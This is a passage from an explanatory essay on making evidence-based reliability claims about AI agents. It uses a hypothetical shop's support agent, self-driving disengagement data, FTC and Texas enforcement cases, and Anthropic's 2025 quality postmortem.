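One hour in the test therefore represents about 78 hours of use, and a 1,000-hour test represents almost nine years. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists the factor as 77, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Testing at 150°C would raise the factor to 258.

Calculating the acceleration factor requires both the test temperature and the temperature in use. A record that says only "1,000 hours at high temperature, no failures" could mean almost nine years of use or almost thirty, depending on the test temperature. The temperature in use matters just as much. In equipment that runs at 85°C, an hour of testing at 125°C is equivalent to only about ten hours of use.

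The activation energy needs evidence too. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship*, a page in a reliability-engineering reference, warns that if engineers assume the activation energy, that assumption alone determines the acceleration factor for a given pair of temperatures. The factor of 78 would instead be 22 at 0.5 eV and about 270 at 0.9 eV.

Researchers have no comparable law for AI agents. Such a law would give the failure rate under ordinary conditions from a measured stress level, and it would have to hold for systems other than the one used to derive it. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why ordinary software lacks one. Software tends to fail because of an unexpected combination of events rather than too much stress. For example, a program can handle a heavy load and then crash on a date in February. Littlewood and Strigini saw stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs.

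Language models differ in that their success often falls gradually as inputs get worse. But a gradual decline in one test doesn't give a formula that works elsewhere. Testers would first need a scale of stress that is comparable across models, and human judgements of difficulty are an unreliable guide. NIST found only a weak relationship between how difficult the writers of a set of expert-level science questions rated them and how difficult they were for AI models.

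Pan and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer. Researchers trained an image classifier, attacked it with altered images at planned strengths, and fitted a model that used the strength and mix of attacks to help track the classifier's errors during retraining. The fitted model relates stress to failure for one classifier and one family of attacks. It doesn't estimate how often the classifier would fail on ordinary photographs.

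Testers can extrapolate to a limited extent from trials with tool faults, because they can calculate how often an agent will meet one. The earlier estimate that the shop's agent would succeed about 93% of the time if 2% of calls failed was made this way. It assumes that the agent handles an occasional fault at least as well as it handled the frequent ones in the test. That is plausible for timeouts, but the shop can easily check it by running some trials with 2% of calls failing.

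Without a law, stress tests can still support several kinds of conclusion. If a condition occurs in real use, testers can apply it at its real level and weight the result, without extrapolating. At harsher levels, they can find where the agent breaks down, compare two versions under the same stress, and check that safeguards stop a bad action before it reaches a customer. A stress test can also disprove a claim. If the shop promised that its agent never skips an identity check, one skipped check within the operating envelope would show the promise is false, however rare the condition that caused it.

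### Turning failures in the field into rates

Once the agent is in service, the shop can test its prediction directly. A random sample of real conversations contains hurried requests and tool faults in the right proportions, so the shop doesn't need an operational profile. If the success rate is around 95%, a weekly check of 200 conversations measures it to within about 3 percentage points, and four weeks of checks to within about 1.5. However, this method finds failures only after customers have experienced them.

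Companies more often have a list of reported failures than a random sample, and a list is hard to interpret without exposure. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with the Californian self-driving records described earlier, which contain 479 disengagements from four companies. Dividing by mileage changes the ranking:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Standard error of the monthly trend |
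|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 0.023 |

Dividing by mileage corrects for how much each company drove, but not for where it drove. If one company tested mainly on quiet roads and another in city traffic, their rates would still reflect different operational profiles.

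Pan and colleagues then asked whether each company was improving. For each company and month, they modelled the expected number of disengagements as

expected events = miles × exp(α + βt)

where t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate and β is the trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time. For Waymo, the estimate was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the monthly counts vary. The simplest model, the Poisson, assumes that events occur independently, which makes the variance of each count equal to its average. Under that assumption, Waymo's estimated trend has a standard error of 0.011 and is nearly two standard errors below zero, a weak sign of improvement. But the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what the Poisson model implies. A difficult route or a faulty software update could have this effect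 by causing several disengagements close together.

Allowing for the extra variation multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016. The trend is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the data are consistent with a fall of about 70% in Waymo's rate over the two years, but also with a rise of more than 25%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

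The analysis combines data from all of a company's cars, so it can't show whether the cars improved or the company replaced the worst ones. The correction for extra variation widens the intervals without explaining what caused the variation. Pan and colleagues also advise against adding crashes to the disengagements, because hundreds of mild events would obscure a few severe ones.

The shop can avoid mistaking a rise in requests for a decline in quality by counting requests as well as failures. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests in November and 20,000 in December, and customers report 40 failures in November and 60 in December. The failure rate falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, although the number of failures rises. The difference in rates could be due to chance, especially if a single outage caused many of November's failures.

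Few outsiders can do this calculation for AI agents. According to Pan and colleagues, public collections of agent incidents help engineers learn how agents fail but can't provide failure rates, because nobody records how much the agents were used. They call for a shared repository that links each failure to the system's version, its operating conditions and its exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

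## What can still be claimed when conditions are missing, mismatched or out of date?

If the online shop lost the results of its tool-fault test, its support agent would work as well as before, but the shop would no longer have a good reason to believe any particular figure for how often the agent succeeds when the payment service is down. A claim giving such a figure would be unsupported, meaning that nobody has adequate evidence for it, though it could still be true.

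People mistake missing evidence for evidence that an agent fails or that it works. A critic may notice that a company never published a fault rate and conclude that its agent can't handle faults. The company may reply that nobody has shown the agent failing, as if that showed it works.

Silence can still be weak evidence of a bad result, depending on how often companies publish good ones. Suppose half of all agents handle faults well. If 90% of companies with good results publish them and 30% of those with bad results do, then about 88% of the companies that publish nothing have bad results. If only 10% of companies with good results and 5% of those with bad results publish, the figure is 51%, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from silence. Published records of AI tests are so often incomplete that the second case is probably closer to the truth.

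### A condition that nobody tested

A missing result leaves a gap that the shop can measure. Call the untested share of use w, and let S be the sum of share × success rate over the conditions it did test. At worst, the agent fails every request in the untested condition, and at best it completes them all, so

S ≤ overall success ≤ S + w

The table applies this to the two operational profiles used earlier, with the tool-fault result removed:

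| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use with failing tools | 2% | 10% |
| Clear requests | 90% × 97% = 87.3 | 60% × 97% = 58.2 |
| Hurried requests | 8% × 88% = 7.0 | 30% × 88% = 26.4 |
| Lowest possible overall success | **94.3%** | **84.6%** |
| Highest possible overall success | **96.3%** | **94.6%** |

The shop's claim that the agent will complete at least 92% of requests still holds under profile A. Sampling error in the two remaining results is at most about 1.7 points, so even the worst case stays above 92%. Under profile B, the claim could be true or false. It would be true if the agent succeeded on at least 74% of requests with failing tools, because 84.6 + 0.1 × 74 = 92. To settle the question, the shop needs a result just precise enough to show whether the agent's success rate on those requests is at least 74%.

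Knowing how a condition works can narrow the limits without a test. If a fifth of tool calls fail and a request needs five calls, about 33% of requests will have no faults. These requests should succeed about 97% of the time, which raises the lower limit under profile B from 84.6% to 87.8%. Assuming that faults never help the agent lowers the upper limit slightly, to 94.3%.

A rare condition can matter a great deal if failures in it are expensive. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month under profile A. An ordinary failure costs €5 in staff time, but a failure during an outage may lead to a duplicate refund and costs €80. The tested conditions produce about 366 failures, which cost €1,830. The 200 untested requests could cost up to €16,000 if they all failed, and would cost €4,800 at the 70% success rate that the shop measured. At that rate, the untested 2% of use would account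 for most of the expected loss, so the shop should test this condition before improving its estimates for the others.

### A condition tested but not described

Suppose the shop reports 93% success "under tool faults" but leaves out the fault rate, so its agent could be fragile or robust. If 2 in 100 calls failed and each request needed five calls, only about 10% of requests would have met a fault. For the overall rate to fall from 97% to 93%, the agent must have completed 55% of the requests that did. If 20 in 100 calls failed, about 67% of requests would have met a fault, and the agent must have completed 91% of them.

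A reader can't match the 93% to any share of real use, so it is little better than a missing result when calculating the weighted average. An attack result without its attempt budget has the same problem.

Two versions can still be compared, however, even when the test conditions are unknown. If the shop runs versions 5.3 and 5.4 through the same undisclosed test and the success rate drops from 93% to 85%, the new version has probably got worse at something the test measures. A tie would be less informative, since both versions might score 97% simply because the test hardly ever produced a fault.

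A missing count of failed calls is often the easiest defect to repair. If the testers kept their logs, someone can count the failures months later and publish the number without running the agent again.

### Test conditions that differ from use

Tests may differ from real use in how common each condition is, or in which conditions occur at all. If 10% of the shop's test requests were hurried and 30% of real customers' requests are, it can reweight its results to match real use, but only if it recorded the success rate for each condition separately. If customers send photos and every test request was text, reweighting won't help because there is no photo result to weight, and the shop can still make a claim only about text requests.

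The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado in 2025 over a mismatch of this second kind. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, and in some places 98.3%, mainly to marketers, advertisers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and Workado hadn't tuned it. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

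The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. In their published results for non-academic text, the best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's writing. The FTC alleges that Workado never tested the tool for any of these other uses.

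The public test results thus included a much more relevant figure than the one in the advertisements. If the students' tests were sound, a claim of about 98% accuracy on research abstracts would still have been justified, but it would have been of little use to a marketer except as a warning not to rely on the tool for blog posts.

The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for the claim when making it, so the FTC didn't have to decide which. A company can therefore break US law by making a claim without evidence, even if the claim might turn out to be true. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final order is dated 21 August 2025.

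When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, without saying that the figure covered only AI-written text. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model correctly identified, and its accuracy on human and AI text combined was 74.5%. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human text. An editor who receives 90% human writing would then see about 92% accuracy, and one who receives 90% AI writing would see about 57%. The FTC also compared the tool to a coin toss, but that comparison fits only its results on AI-written text.

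### The Texas case

The Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies is harder to classify. Pieces sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) below 1 per 100,000. The attorney general's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) says that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate".

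Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The company says in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, and insists it reported its accuracy correctly. The settlement requires Pieces to disclose more clearly how it measures performance and how its products could cause harm.

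The very small rate quoted in the press release means little without its conditions. It has no unit, and 1 per 100,000 statements would be 1 per 5,000 summaries if each summary contained 20 statements. A hospital would also need to know what counted as "severe" and who decided. The press release contains no competing measurement, so it doesn't establish that the true rate was higher, and it doesn't identify a particular difference between testing and hospital use.

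The reliability rate a company can claim also depends on how many summaries were checked. By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 independently checked summaries without a severe error to support a rate below 1 per 100,000. Checking 3,000 without finding one would support only a rate below 1 per 1,000. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but only those independently checked count toward the 300,000.

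### Newer cases and a narrower policy

US enforcement has narrowed since late 2025. That December, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. The agency decided that the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool illegal and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dual approach, in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do but still acts against false statements about their capabilities.

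The FTC took the same position in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, an AI system's wrong answers don't necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely those answers are. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* adds that the statement doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by technical limits. It would still be risky for the shop to inflate its success rate, but an honest claim of 92% would not become unlawful just because the other 8% of requests fail.

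The newer cases have less to do with test conditions. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an advertising service that supposedly used AI to listen to people's conversations. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists. In March, Air AI settled charges that included misrepresenting how well its services performed, though The National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) shows that the case was mainly about promised earnings and refunds.

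The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a November lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled the public and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The allegations concern how OpenAI ran its tests more than any success rate it advertised. Workado is still the clearest example of a company advertising a result from one set of conditions as if it applied to another.

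### Conditions or results chosen afterwards

Choosing the best result after seeing them all makes a system look better than it is, even if every number is accurate. Suppose the shop tries ten versions of its system prompt, runs 100 trials with each, and the agent's true success rate is 90% with every version. Chance alone will spread the results by about 3 points either way. The best of the ten results will average about 94%, and there is roughly a 45% chance that at least one will reach 95%.

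A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because the usual formula assumes that the shop would have reported the result whatever it was. The reader needs to know how many tests the shop ran and why it chose this one. The shop can fix the problem by testing the winning prompt again on new requests. It can report the second result without correction, as long as it would have reported a bad one too.

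Some claims hold even when the results were selected. If one run out of ten succeeds, the agent can do the task at least sometimes, however that run was chosen. A counterexample still disproves a promise, even if a critic searched for months to find it. Selected results are good evidence of what can happen but poor evidence of how often it happens. In its comment to NIST, Princeton University likewise warned evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability, because a success may be luck.

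The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the Workado settlement requires the company to keep the tests behind its claims and any tests, complaints or other evidence that contradict them. It must keep these for five years after it last makes the claim. An investigator can then compare the result Workado advertises with the ones it leaves out.

### A system that has changed since the test

A dated result stays true after the system changes, but it is no longer a reason to expect the same performance. Version 5.3 of the shop's agent completed 97% of clear requests in November 2026, which doesn't show that the changed agent customers use today will do the same. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when a system's model, tools or document collection changes. The order against Workado reflects the same idea by requiring the company to have sufficiently timely evidence each time it repeats a claim,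 so a test that supported an advertisement in 2025 may not support the same advertisement in 2027.

Changes are easy to miss when another company runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although the model itself hadn't changed. Starting on 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

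Some customers were affected far more than that average, because once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18%, so a test through one provider could have missed a fault that was common at another.

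Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but these steps didn't reveal the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The first user reports were hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent.

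An average can hide such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misdirected requests did, so suppose they succeeded 75% of the time instead of 95%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points. A standard comparison would need about 300,000 requests from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If the later requests all came from the worst hour, when 16% were affected, about 940 from each period would be enough. If the logs showed which kind of server handled each request, the comparison would need only about 50 from each kind.

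Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The shop can do something similar from outside by rerunning its 200 tasks every week and investigating any gap of more than 1.2 points from the earlier result. Chance produces a gap that large about 5% of the time, so the shop should expect two or three false alarms a year. It can check each alarm with a second run before taking the agent offline.

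### What to retest after a change

The shop should retest the requests that the change could affect. Even a small edit can affect many requests, since a sentence added to the system prompt becomes part of every conversation.

| What changed | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or its provider | Every success rate | Repeat the full test |
| System prompt | Possibly every success rate | Test a sample from each condition, and repeat the full test if results move |
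| Data format of one tool | Results for tasks that use the tool | Rerun those tasks, with and without tool faults |
| Refund policy | The right answers and the failure definition | Rerun refund tasks and score them by the new policy |
| Help pages or product list | Answers based on the changed pages | Rerun tasks that depend on them |
| Refund limit raised above €200 | The evidence that software stops expensive mistakes | Test refunds between the old limit and the new one |
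| Customers' habits | The weights | Recalculate, and run new trials only for conditions that were never tested |

Suppose the refund tool starts writing dates differently and 80 of the shop's 200 tasks use it. Running each of those 80 five times under nominal conditions and five times with tool faults takes 800 trials. The shop should also check a few tasks that the change shouldn't affect. It could run 40 that succeeded in all five earlier runs, once each. If the change had broken one in 20 such requests, the 40 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The whole retest takes 840 trials, compared with 3,000 for the full test.

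Checking the supposedly unaffected tasks is worth the small effort. In another of Anthropic's three faults, engineers rewrote part of the software that chooses each next word. They believed they had fixed the cause of an older problem, so they removed a temporary workaround for it. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which sometimes produced completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A retest limited to the problem they had meant to fix could easily have missed this bug.

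Until the retest is complete, the shop can treat the changed part as an untested condition. If a change affects only foreign-currency refunds, which make up 4% of clear requests, and the agent still succeeds on 97% of the rest, its overall success rate on clear requests is between 93.1% and 97.1%. That may be good enough to keep the agent running. A new language model could affect every request, so the same calculation would give a range of 0% to 100%.

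An agent that learns from its own work can change without anyone releasing a new version. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change the agent keeps as a repair, giving it a version number and testing the system again. This makes sense for occasional model updates but would be impractical for a support agent that saves a note after every conversation. The shop would do better to limit what the notes can influence and regularly check a sample of conversations.

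### Can anything replace a stress record?

Good field data can support a reliability claim without a stress test. For a claim about next month's average, a random sample of 2,000 real conversations is better evidence than a stress test with guessed weights.

But the sample covers only what happened while the shop was collecting it. If the payment service has a serious outage once a year on average, a three-month sample has a 78% chance of containing none. Such a sample would provide no evidence about how the agent behaves in an outage. The shop also has to record which version handled each conversation. Otherwise, it might average the results of three versions and report a figure that isn't accurate for any of them.

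A company might also keep its record private and let an auditor inspect it. The auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the numbers are right and that the company didn't hide worse results. But the auditor doesn't know every buyer's customers and tools, so they can't tell a buyer whether the test resembles the buyer's own use. The public claim therefore still has to include the main conditions.

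The Workado settlement shows how little of a private record may reach customers. The order requires the company to keep its test data, its methods and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use. The FTC can require the company to produce these records within ten days. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing too, but it declined, saying that the order already gave consumers substantial protection. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence on Workado's website. Although one of its definitions still mentions this duty, the order as issued does not impose it, so customers depend on the FTC to examine the records.

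A careful company can narrow a claim until it is true but useless, so precision shouldn't be the only goal. "Version 5.3 completed 970 of 1,000 trials on 200 rewritten requests from September" is almost impossible to dispute, but it gives customers no assurance about any other use. To be useful, a claim has to apply beyond the test. The company can extend it by testing more conditions or by stating the assumptions that connect the test to real use. Customers can then dispute any assumption that doesn't fit their case.

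### Rewriting an overbroad claim

The shop's original announcement, strengthened a little by its marketing department, might read:

> Our support agent reliably completes 97% of customer requests.

A version that the evidence supports would be:

> From December 2026 to February 2027, we expect version 5.3 of our support agent to complete at least 92% of text-only requests from customers who aren't trying to misuse it. This assumes that at most 8% of requests are hurriedly worded and at most 2% arrive while a fifth of tool calls are failing. In our November tests, the agent completed 97% of clear requests, 88% of hurried ones and 70% of clear ones when a fifth of tool calls failed. We count a request as complete only if the agent either takes the right action, checks the customer's identity and gives correct information, or hands over to staff when our policy requires it. We have not tested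 requests with photos. If the agent changes in a way that could affect this claim, we will withdraw the claim until we have retested the affected parts.

Each change repairs a specific fault in the original:

| Original wording | What was wrong | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our support agent" | It would appear to cover every future version | Version 5.3, with a rule for changes |
| "reliably" | It had no period and no failure definition | Three months, and a rule for what counts as complete |
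| "97%" | It was the best of three results | At least 92% overall, with all three results shown |
| "customer requests" | It included photos and attacks | Text-only requests from customers who aren't misusing the agent |

The new version is too long for a banner. The shop could advertise "We expect our agent to complete at least 92 in 100 text requests this winter" and put the rest directly underneath.
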